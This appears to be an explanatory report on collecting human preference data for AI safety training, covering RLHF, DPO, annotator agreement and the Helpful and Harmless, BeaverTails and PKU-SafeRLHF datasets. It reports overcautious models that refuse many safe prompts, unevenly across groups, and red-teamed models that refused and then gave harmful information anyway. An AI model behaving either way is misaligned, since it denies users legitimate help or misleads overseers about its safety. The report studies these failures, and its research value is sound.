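# Human preference data for AI safety training: the difficulty of overall ratings and the effects of annotator disagreement

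## How safety preference data is collected and used in training

Human preference data is a record of people's judgements about which of two or more answers from a language model is better. Developers collect it because much of what they want from an answer, such as tact or a sense of when to decline, is hard to define with a formula but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. The best-known way of training on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games and later to models that summarise text, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then collects preferences and uses them to train a reward model, a second model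 that gives any answer a score, and finally trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Safety preference data is preference data for requests where a bad answer could hurt somebody. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes a model, judges the answers. The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer.

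### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I give it to make it sleep?" The message doesn't make clear whether the user is looking after the dog while the neighbour is away or plans to throw something over the fence.

A safety dataset needs clearly harmful prompts (how to poison a dog without a vet noticing). It also needs ordinary prompts (how much exercise a beagle needs), because a model trained only on harmful requests may learn to refuse by default, and boundary prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones (which garden plants are poisonous to dogs). Sorting prompts into these types takes some judgement. The barking-dog prompt, for example, is a boundary prompt if the user is a dog-sitter and a harmful one otherwise.

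Real users supply many of the prompts used to collect preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, drew mostly on prompts that customers had sent to the company's API, after filtering out duplicates and personal information. Developers also pay people to provoke bad behaviour, which they call red teaming. For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), participants held open-ended conversations with an assistant and tried to make it say harmful things, choosing topics they could tolerate. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used fresh red teaming before its second and third rounds of training. In some of the successful attacks, the model refused but gave the harmful information anyway, or gave it first and then criticised it.

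Next the developer samples answers, usually from a recent version of the model being trained. Say answer A suggests earplugs, talking to the neighbour and a noise complaint, and warns that sedating someone else's dog can kill it. Answer B says all of that and also names a drug that vets prescribe for anxious dogs, with a dose by weight. B is more useful if the dog-sitter is asking, but more dangerous if the angry neighbour is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and that a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

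Annotators generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritize when judging which answer is better, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). The wording of the instructions can decide which answer is labelled better. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used two pools of conversations. In the helpfulness pool, annotators picked the more helpful answer. In the red-teaming pool, they picked the more harmful one, and training treated the other as better. In the barking dog example, annotators would pick B in the helpfulness pool because it is more helpful. They would also pick B in the red-teaming pool because it is more harmful, so training would treat A as the better answer.

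As a side effect of that design, helpfulness conversations drifted towards better behaviour and red-teaming conversations towards worse, because the annotators' choices steered each conversation. The researchers came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let annotators mostly choose the answer that improves the conversation.

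### What the annotator writes down

A label can take several forms. In the table, C and D are two further answers to the dog prompt.

| Form | What the annotator records | What training gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A is better, perhaps with a strength such as "slightly" | One preference pair |
| Ranking | A, then C, then B, then D | Six preference pairs |
| Score | 4 out of 5 for A, 3 out of 5 for B | A pair, if the developer matches a high score with a lower one |
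| Category | B "could help someone harm an animal" | No pair, but a label for a classifier or a cost model, which scores harm alone |

In practice, annotators mostly choose between answers or rank them. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. They also collected scores from 1 to 7 and category labels, such as whether an answer contained violent content, but used those for evaluation. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie.

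Before training the reward model, developers often reduce annotators' rankings and ratings to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. This discards how strongly the annotator preferred one response to the other. An annotator who slightly preferred response A and one who found response B appalling therefore contribute identical data.

### Quality checks and agreement

Quality control starts before labelling, with the choice of annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. Developers can also discard doubtful labels after collecting them. Anthropic's 2022 team kept a comparison only if the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference. This removes noise, but it must also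 remove some prompts on which a careful annotator was undecided, and those are useful in safety work.

Commercial contracts schedule time to check the data. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract, worth around $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early data. Buyers also have to check that humans produced the labels. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's contractors had cheated by using AI. Some reportedly lost their jobs over it (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI contractors were reportedly fired for using AI to train ChatGPT*).

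The usual statistic for label quality is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues found a rate of 72.6% among the annotators who labeled their training data. A separate group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Both figures cover all kinds of prompts, not just safety prompts.

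Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. For example, two annotators might label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Each flags 12 as unsafe, but only 2 of those answers are the same. They agree on those 2 and on the 78 that neither flagged, so their agreement rate is 80%. Two people flagging 12 answers each at random would agree on about 79, so these annotators barely do better than chance at flagging the same answers as unsafe.

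Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.20. The annotators produced 200 labels, 176 safe and 24 unsafe, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 0.212. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.212, or about 0.06. If the annotators had still agreed on 80% of answers but half the labels had been unsafe (40 answers flagged by both, 40 by neither), alpha would be about 0.60.

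This is less of a problem for choices between two answers, because the answers can appear in random order, which makes chance agreement about one half. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.45, which is better than chance but still leaves a lot of disagreement.

### From labels to a reward

If ten annotators compare A and B and seven choose A, an aggregation rule has to turn their labels into training data. A majority vote records "A is better" and discards the three votes for B. Other rules keep all ten labels, and the choice of rule affects the finished model. If the budget allows only one annotator per pair, there is nothing to aggregate. The label will then be "B is better" three times in ten, and the data won't show that annotators disagreed.

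The standard link between labels and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to every reward would not change any prediction, because only the differences matter. The difference equals the logarithm of the odds, so a 70/30 split among annotators corresponds to a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

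To fit the reward model, the developer takes a language model, changes it to output a single number, and adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. The aggregation rule affects which difference in scores gives the lowest loss. With all ten labels in the data, seven push the difference up and three push it down, and the loss is lowest at a difference of 0.85. With only the majority label, the loss is 0.31 at a difference of 1 and 0.05 at a difference of 3, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. The data then no longer shows that annotators were split on this pair. The difference will not grow without limit in practice, because other pairs constrain the reward model and developers usually go through the data only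 once to avoid overfitting.

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it in place of the annotators. An algorithm, which in the InstructGPT work was proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Because a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, the developer subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, a reward difference d multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by exp(d/β). Suppose annotators prefer A by seven to three, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85, and the starting model wrote both answers equally often.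 If β is 1, the trained model also favors A by seven to three. If β is 0.1, it is nearly 4,800 times as likely to write A as B, so a modest majority among annotators can become a nearly fixed rule in the model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the optimum just described can be solved for the reward. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the answer and the starting model's. When this expression is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the common term cancels, leaving a loss that a developer can compute from the preference pairs and the two models' probabilities. Ordinary training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected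 one. In the paper's experiments, DPO's performance was similar to or better than that of PPO-based methods, with almost no tuning. DPO takes less compute and has spread widely, and Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct. However, Lambert describes how the probability of both answers can fall, with the rejected one falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that nobody labelled, which would be undesirable in safety training.

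### What developers disclose

None of the leading developers explains in detail how it currently labels safety data. Lambert writes that companies regard human data as a competitive advantage, which is probably part of the reason. Their published work describes a mix of human and model labels.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) states that workers from data platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The section on these workers is two sentences long and gives no headcount, guidelines or agreement rates. Anthropic also invented Constitutional AI, the best-known method for having a model label preference data. A language model reads two answers alongside a written principle and picks the answer that better fits the principle. According to Lambert, Anthropic still uses this method.

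OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under the EU's AI Act, lists data from vendors and from users of its products, and says that models may generate training examples for safety among other purposes. The summary does not mention preference labels. In an undated privacy document, OpenAI lists the sources of its human feedback as AI trainers, red teamers, employees, and users whose settings allow it. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a growing use of synthetic data.

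The most detailed account of the human raters' work comes from a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts, partly to make the model less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

Cost is much of the reason developers use models to label preferences. Lambert estimates that for 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than model labels. NVIDIA has combined human preferences from Scale AI with feedback from language models. Nobody has established exactly where each kind of label works better, including for safety.

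### Four views on what to collect

Researchers disagree on what to ask annotators about the barking-dog answers. Some favour a single overall judgement that covers every quality of the answer, which is close to what Ouyang and colleagues did. Others prefer separate labels for helpfulness and harm, so that the developer sets the trade-off between them. Advocates of written rules would break the judgement into narrow yes-or-no questions, which people or grader models (language models that check answers against criteria) can settle one at a time. A fourth group treats the seven-to-three split as information about people and would keep each annotator's label in the data.

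## The case for one overall judgement, and why that judgement is hard to make

The simplest question to ask about the two barking-dog answers is which one is better overall. The annotator reads both, weighs whatever seems to matter and clicks once. There is a good case for collecting data this way, much of it based on how people make judgements.

### Why developers ask for a single choice

Comparing two answers is usually easier than scoring one. Someone who can't decide whether an answer deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 may easily see that it is better than another answer. Scores also depend on the scorer, since some people are generous and others strict. Comparisons reduce much of this problem because the same person judges both answers at the same time.

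Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They ran seven experiments, with 100 people in each, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants gave numerical answers, such as the distance between two cities. Others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger one. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups.

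| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
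| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate on every task, although taglines and search results have no correct answer, so accuracy on those two tasks means agreement between participants. Comparing barely helped on the tagline task, which is the closest to judging a chatbot because participants had to consider originality, clarity and relevance together. The evidence that comparing is easier is strong for circles and distances but weaker for judgements that mix several qualities. A comparison also carries less information than a score, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparing only where its error is low enough. They suggest checking this with a few items whose true answers are known, but safety prompts rarely have such answers.

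People's answers seem to depend on whether they are asked to compare items or score them. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analysed six Mechanical Turk experiments and found that the statistical difference between direct comparisons and scores converted into comparisons was clearest on the more subjective tasks. The test can't show which of the two is closer to what people really want.

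A second argument is that people can weigh qualities in context. A formula for combining helpfulness and harm needs a weight for each, and weights that suit cookery questions may be wrong for questions about medicines. With an overall judgement, nobody has to fix the weights in advance. The annotator instructions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrast a user who describes a painful personal situation and may need empathy with one who has a practical question and wants a concise answer. They tell annotators to "use your overall judgment".

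Overall judgement can also catch faults that no rule lists. In another example from those instructions, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The assistant gives sensible advice but attributes it to its son Cody. The answer might pass a checklist for relevance, friendliness and correctness, but a person would see at once that a chatbot has no son. A developer can write a rule against this kind of fault only after somebody has noticed it.

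Another question is who should make the trade-off. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can apply the developer's views to new cases, provide evidence on matters such as whether an answer is harmful, or exercise some authority as representatives of the public. Simply asking people which answer they prefer fits the last role well, because it lets them settle the trade-off themselves. But Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no such authority, which would require a random or representative group and a developer that agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

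### How Anthropic built the Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is the best-known public collection of human preference data for safety training. It keeps helpfulness and red teaming in separate pools, so it is not a pure case of overall judgement. Within each pool, though, annotators made one choice per pair and largely decided for themselves what the criterion meant. The helpfulness criterion was also broad, since the instructions asked annotators to reward honesty and politeness and described a polite refusal as the right response to a highly inappropriate request.

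Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave annotators little guidance. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. They selected annotators by spot-checking their writing, expecting that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge answers well. But when the researchers first reviewed their workforce, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. In a sample of around 320 comparisons, annotators' choices matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time. A group this small, selected in this way, would not have the authority that Coyne describes.

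The data came in three rounds:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons involved answers from the earliest model. Annotators compared answers from later, improved models for helpfulness but rarely for harm.

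The rule of picking the more harmful answer had a practical advantage, because some annotators got confused and made mistakes when asked to provoke the model and then choose the least harmful answer. But the rule also meant that annotators never looked for a good answer to a harmful request, so the data mostly contained examples of what to avoid. The researchers wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

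### What the audit found

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset this process had produced in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. By then, more than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset, and developers had used it to train over 200 models. The auditors read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then hand-sorted a random 10% (about 4,200) of the 42,000 conversations labelled as the harmless choice.

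Only 11.8% of the answers were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem and gave advice. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because annotators in those cases could choose only between a harmful answer and a less harmful one. Annotators had not endorsed any of these answers, but had only picked the other answer in each pair as the more harmful.

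The prompts also varied in severity, because annotators had no definition of harm. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked the assistant what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record severity, so training gives these conversations equal weight.

The auditors labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so nobody knows how well a second reader would agree with their labels. A harmful answer in the "chosen" position isn't necessarily a mistake, since a preference pair only records that one answer was judged better than the other. The finding matters most when developers train a model to imitate the chosen answers, as the auditors did in their own experiments before applying DPO.

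The auditors ran those experiments on three small, older models with little previous safety training: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. Versions trained only on the helpfulness pool refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. Versions trained on the full dataset refused 44% to 63% of them, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. Refusal rates also varied with the group of people mentioned. The GPT-2 version refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding the question may count as a refusal. The rates are therefore a rough measure of how cautious the models were, but this doesn't account for the difference between groups.

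### Why the choice is hard on safety prompts

Some of the dataset's problems come from weak early models and the rule for red-teaming. Better models and a different rule would help, but choosing the better answer overall would still be hard. For example, a user might ask how to lose ten pounds in the two weeks before a wedding. Answer A gives a detailed crash diet with a short warning, while answer B suggests modest changes and a visit to a doctor. The annotators might all agree that A deserves 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, while B deserves 4 and 7.

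An annotator who puts 0.6 of the weight on help and 0.4 on safety prefers A, which gets a total of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, while B gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2. An annotator who puts only 0.3 of the weight on help prefers B, because A then gets 5.2 and B gets 6.1. The two annotators agree on how helpful and how safe each answer is, but they still choose differently. The totals are equal when the weight on help is 3/7, or about 0.43, so a single choice shows only whether an annotator's weight on help is above or below that value.

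The label may not show whether an annotator's preference comes from how they weigh help and safety or from their view of the facts. A third annotator might give the two equal weight but think the crash diet is more dangerous and score it 2 for safety. This annotator would prefer B by 5.5 to 5.0, giving the same label as the second annotator.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes the annotator's identity and the criterion they used. One of the paper's examples is the Helpful and Harmless dataset. When a developer trains one reward model on both of its pools, the input doesn't show whether an annotator was judging help or harm.

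Refusals make the weighting problem worse. If the diet example also includes a flat refusal that scores 0 for help and 10 for safety, the annotator who puts a weight of 0.3 on help rates it 7.0, above both A and B. The one who puts 0.6 on help rates it 4.0, below both. With these scores, B never comes first, except in a three-way tie when the weight on help is 3/7. A moderate difference in priorities therefore decides between a crash diet and no answer at all, and neither annotator picks the sensible compromise. Defenders of overall judgement could fairly reply that people don't apply fixed weights like this, and would mark down a refusal that insults a harmless user. Some probably would. But *Constitutional AI* later reported that Anthropic's annotators had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

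When both answers are bad, an annotator has to judge which harm seems worse, for example a racist joke or a tip for shoplifting. Two good answers are also hard to rank. Anthropic's researchers found that their final reward model predicted annotators' choices 74% of the time on the first round of data, 70% on the second and 67% on the third, as the answers improved. They also tried having annotators review one another's conversations. People who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting annotators by agreement could have removed those doing the most useful work.

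The harm in an answer can also depend on who is asking. A crash diet is bad for most people but far more dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An annotator who sees only the prompt has to imagine the user, and two annotators with the same priorities can imagine different people. The annotators for the Helpful and Harmless dataset wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they had in mind, but the reward model's input was only the text.

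Annotators also can't check some of the claims they rate. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes guidelines for people rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. The guidelines allowed raters to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and included the line, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Anthropic asked its annotators to check specific claims, but its researchers didn't expect much checking, and annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

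Raters can prefer fluent answers that are wrong, a known weakness of preference data that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists under "confidence bias". A reward model can learn the same preference. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test in which one answer admits not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the other gives a polished explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the polished answer much higher. On a safety prompt, the equivalent error could be a confidently stated wrong dose.

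### The conditions annotators work in

An overall judgement takes time and clear instructions, and many data workers report having neither. In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The metrics workers had to meet to stay in good standing were somewhat unclear to 50% and very unclear to 36%. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 13% said they never received tasks they weren't trained for.

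In the interviews, one former worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on a text as long as an essay. On a different task, the same worker had two hours to make a model misbehave, and earned nothing if it didn't misbehave in time. That gives workers a strong incentive to use whichever attack works fastest, which may not be the one the developer would learn most from. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip material outside their expertise, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. If the part they don't understand is the dangerous one, an overall rating based on the rest could be badly wrong.

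The survey has clear limits. Its organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may attract people with complaints, and respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who compare chatbot answers. It also relied on workers' reports and did not measure how many labels were wrong. Still, other reporting is consistent with it. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays a Guardian investigation in which people rating Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic, at $16 to $21 an hour, described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites media reports that some GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Job losses like these could discourage other workers from pointing out that an instruction makes no sense.

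Oxford Economics' *Impact of Data Annotation* (2025), a study for the data vendor Scale AI, gives a more favourable picture of the workforce. It found that 84% of the US annotators it surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree. Both accounts can be true, since annotators with degrees may still have only five minutes for a task. Payment methods also affect how annotators work. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk annotators by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations, and found it easier to encourage high-quality work from people it could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk group still produced about 80% of the data.

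### How defenders reply

Defenders of overall judgement can accept most of this and argue that better data collection would fix it. But Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was unclear how best to collect feedback on highly subjective preferences and values.

The most obvious remedy is better training and clearer instructions. *Better pay, clearer guidance*, a commentary from Oxford, argues that clearer instructions and higher pay can improve annotators' accuracy, and that developers have a financial reason to invest in them. Calibration exercises and regular audits can also catch annotators whose standards drift. These measures should reduce misunderstandings and careless mistakes, but they don't tell annotators who is asking. Instructions can also make annotators agree about the diet answers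 by telling everyone to give help and safety equal weight, but then the developer has fixed the weights in advance, which overall judgement was meant to avoid. By Coyne's distinction, training annotators to match the developer makes sense if their job is to apply the developer's views, but defeats the purpose if they are supposed to represent the public.

Another approach is to stop forcing annotators to choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge", with no penalty for using them, and suggests that frequent use may point to ambiguous items or unclear criteria. Anthropic similarly instructed annotators to choose a button near the middle of the scale when two answers were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. The researchers then left out the weakest preferences.

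A tie option would help most when both answers are bad or when annotators can't check the claims. It would do less for the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. An annotator who puts exactly 3/7 of the weight on helpfulness would call the two diet answers a tie, although they differ greatly. Someone comparing two nearly identical answers would also call them a tie, so the developer would see the same label for a hard safety decision and a trivial difference in wording. A developer that discards ties would lose both comparisons. Rushed annotators might also click "unsure" just to move on. In the union survey, more than 60% of respondents with time estimates said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short.

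Strength-of-preference scales keep more information than a plain choice between two answers. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a plain choice shows which answer is less harmful but not by how much. For Llama 2, Meta asked annotators to use labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". A developer can turn these labels into a margin, a number subtracted from the difference between the two answers' rewards when calculating the loss. Without a margin, a reward difference of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the difference has to reach 2 for the same loss. Larger margins for stronger preferences therefore train the model to separate those rewards further.

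Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when context is hidden, standard reward training ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. Suppose six of ten annotators give help and safety equal weight and slightly prefer diet answer A, by 6.0 to 5.5. The other four give help a weight of only 0.1 and strongly prefer B, by 6.7 to 4.4. A wins six comparisons to four and so ranks first, although B has the higher average score, 5.98 to 5.36. Strength labels could show the developer that the minority felt more strongly.

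Strength labels would not show why an annotator preferred one answer. They also bring back the problem that comparisons were supposed to solve, because one annotator's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better". Feng and colleagues add that human margins are expensive and subjective on safety questions. They instead estimate the margin from a language model's internal representations of the two answers. In their tests, this raised the reward model's accuracy in picking the harmless answer by about 2%. But the estimate measures only harm, so it already departs from overall judgement.

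Developers can also ask more people about each pair of answers. This works very well against random mistakes. If everyone would prefer the same answer on reflection but each person mistakenly picks the other one 20% of the time, a majority of five annotators is right about 94% of the time. Adding annotators is much less useful when people have different priorities. If 60% of potential annotators prefer answer A, a majority of five will choose A only about 68% of the time, so the label still depends heavily on who is working that day. A much larger panel would choose A almost every time and measure the 60% quite precisely, at a dollar or more per label. The developer would still have to decide whether a 60% majority should determine what the model tells someone who wants to lose ten pounds in two weeks.

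## The case for judging helpfulness and harm separately

In *Safe RLHF*, a group at Peking University argues that the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness confuses annotators and biases their labels. The group proposes that annotators judge each quality without considering the other, and that the developer make the trade-off instead. The developer decides how much harm to accept and writes that decision into the training setup as a number that other people can read and change.

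Asking about helpfulness and harm separately might keep differences in priorities from showing up as disagreement. In the diet example, the two annotators with different priorities chose different answers, but they would have given identical labels if the developer had asked two separate questions. The third annotator, who thought the crash diet was more dangerous than the others did, would have given the same labels too.

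### How annotators labelled BeaverTails

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails*, which they believe was the first dataset to separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. The questions were provocative, and many came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often gave harmful answers, wrote several answers to each. The larger version has 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and more than three people labelled each one on average.

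In the first stage, an annotator reads one question with one answer and checks them against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. The label covers the question and answer together, so "I agree!" is unsafe as a reply to a racist remark, and a harmful question can belong to a safe pair if the answer removes the risk.

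In the second stage, annotators see all the answers to a question, along with their safety labels, and rank them twice. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one. A bare refusal counts as safe, but under the guidelines it ranks below an answer that adds advice, facts or legal context. In the helpfulness ranking, annotators ignore safety, law and morality, because "what is important is to get the job done". If somebody asks for help planning a crime, the more detailed plan ranks higher.

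Under these rules, the barking-dog answer that names a drug and a dose would rank first for helpfulness. Its safety label is harder to settle, because whether annotators think the dose creates a risk of animal abuse still depends on whether they imagine a dog-sitter or an angry neighbour asking.

### Why the first procedure failed

For the first two weeks, annotators worked in one pass, judging whether each pair was safe, without the category questions, and then ranking the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers and annotators disagreed about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, whether a factual error makes an answer harmful, and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Much of the early data was unusable because a ranking is of little use if the safety label it depends on is wrong.

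Inspections made the problem obvious. The data company's inspectors reviewed each batch first. The researchers then checked at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They rejected every batch they inspected in those two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and Ji and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the two-stage procedure with its 14 category questions.

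This is weaker support for judging helpfulness and harm separately than it appears, because the failed procedure already ranked the two separately. The new procedure replaced one broad question about safety with 14 narrow ones. Annotators also had two months of practice, and the company and the researchers met almost daily. The 90% threshold measures agreement with the researchers, so annotators could pass by learning the researchers' views without sharing them. The researchers did not require 100% agreement, partly because that could have added more of their own biases to the data.

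Those views matter because the guidelines contain many contestable judgements. For example, both a strong opinion about a politician's supporters and instructions for making an illegal gun are labelled unsafe.

### What PKU-SafeRLHF added

*PKU-SafeRLHF*, a later dataset by Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), adds a measure of severity. It has 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three severity levels:

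| Level | Definition | Example: cybercrime | Example: animal abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight or limited harm, within the law, that people can deal with themselves | An online prank | Abusing a single animal of an unprotected species |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage, possibly including someone's death, that needs professional or government help | Hacking a small business's server | Abusing or slaughtering a group of animals |
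| Severe | Grave harm to whole groups that needs a national or international response | Hacking vital national infrastructure | Wiping out an animal population |

The scale mostly measures how far a harm spreads. Poisoning the neighbour's dog would probably count as minor, and killing one person as moderate. The severity labels help train a separate moderation model, which flags dangerous conversations. The cost model learns only from the safe/unsafe labels and the harmlessness rankings, so severity affects it only if annotators consider severity when ranking.

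Annotators on this project worked with OpenAI's GPT-4, which suggested labels and explained its reasoning before they decided. GPT-4 also did the first inspection, checking 20% of the labelled data and sending back batches with a pass rate below 80%. Human inspectors and then researchers checked further samples against a threshold of 85%. The team reports that working with GPT-4 made the labels more consistent. Showing all the annotators suggestions from the same model would be expected to have that effect, so the result doesn't show that the labels were more accurate. The team also excluded questions that needed expert knowledge or depended purely on personal taste, which presumably removed some of the hardest disagreements.

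Annotators judged the same pairs of answers both overall and separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is the most useful addition for researchers, who can compare the two methods without worrying that one set had easier questions. In the group's own tests, models trained on the separate labels did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Overlapping categories and overlapping qualities

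The harm categories overlap. The correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55 in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the correlation between hate speech and discrimination is about 0.41 in BeaverTails. This has little effect on the safe/unsafe label, because one flag is enough to make a question-answer pair unsafe. It would matter if a developer measured harm by counting flags. One PKU-SafeRLHF answer, about bribing an official, is flagged for privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime, but that doesn't make it three times as harmful as an answer with one flag. BeaverTails found that the number of flags was a poor guide to how harmful an answer was.

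The overlap between helpfulness and harm is a more serious objection. The bribery question came from a user whose company faced a lawsuit. One answer explained how to pay the bribe through an intermediary, and the other warned that bribery is illegal and recommended a lawyer. The dataset records the second answer as both less harmful and more helpful, but under the BeaverTails guidelines the first should have been rated more helpful. The annotator may have let safety influence the helpfulness judgement, or may have reasonably thought that a lawyer would help this user more than a bribe.

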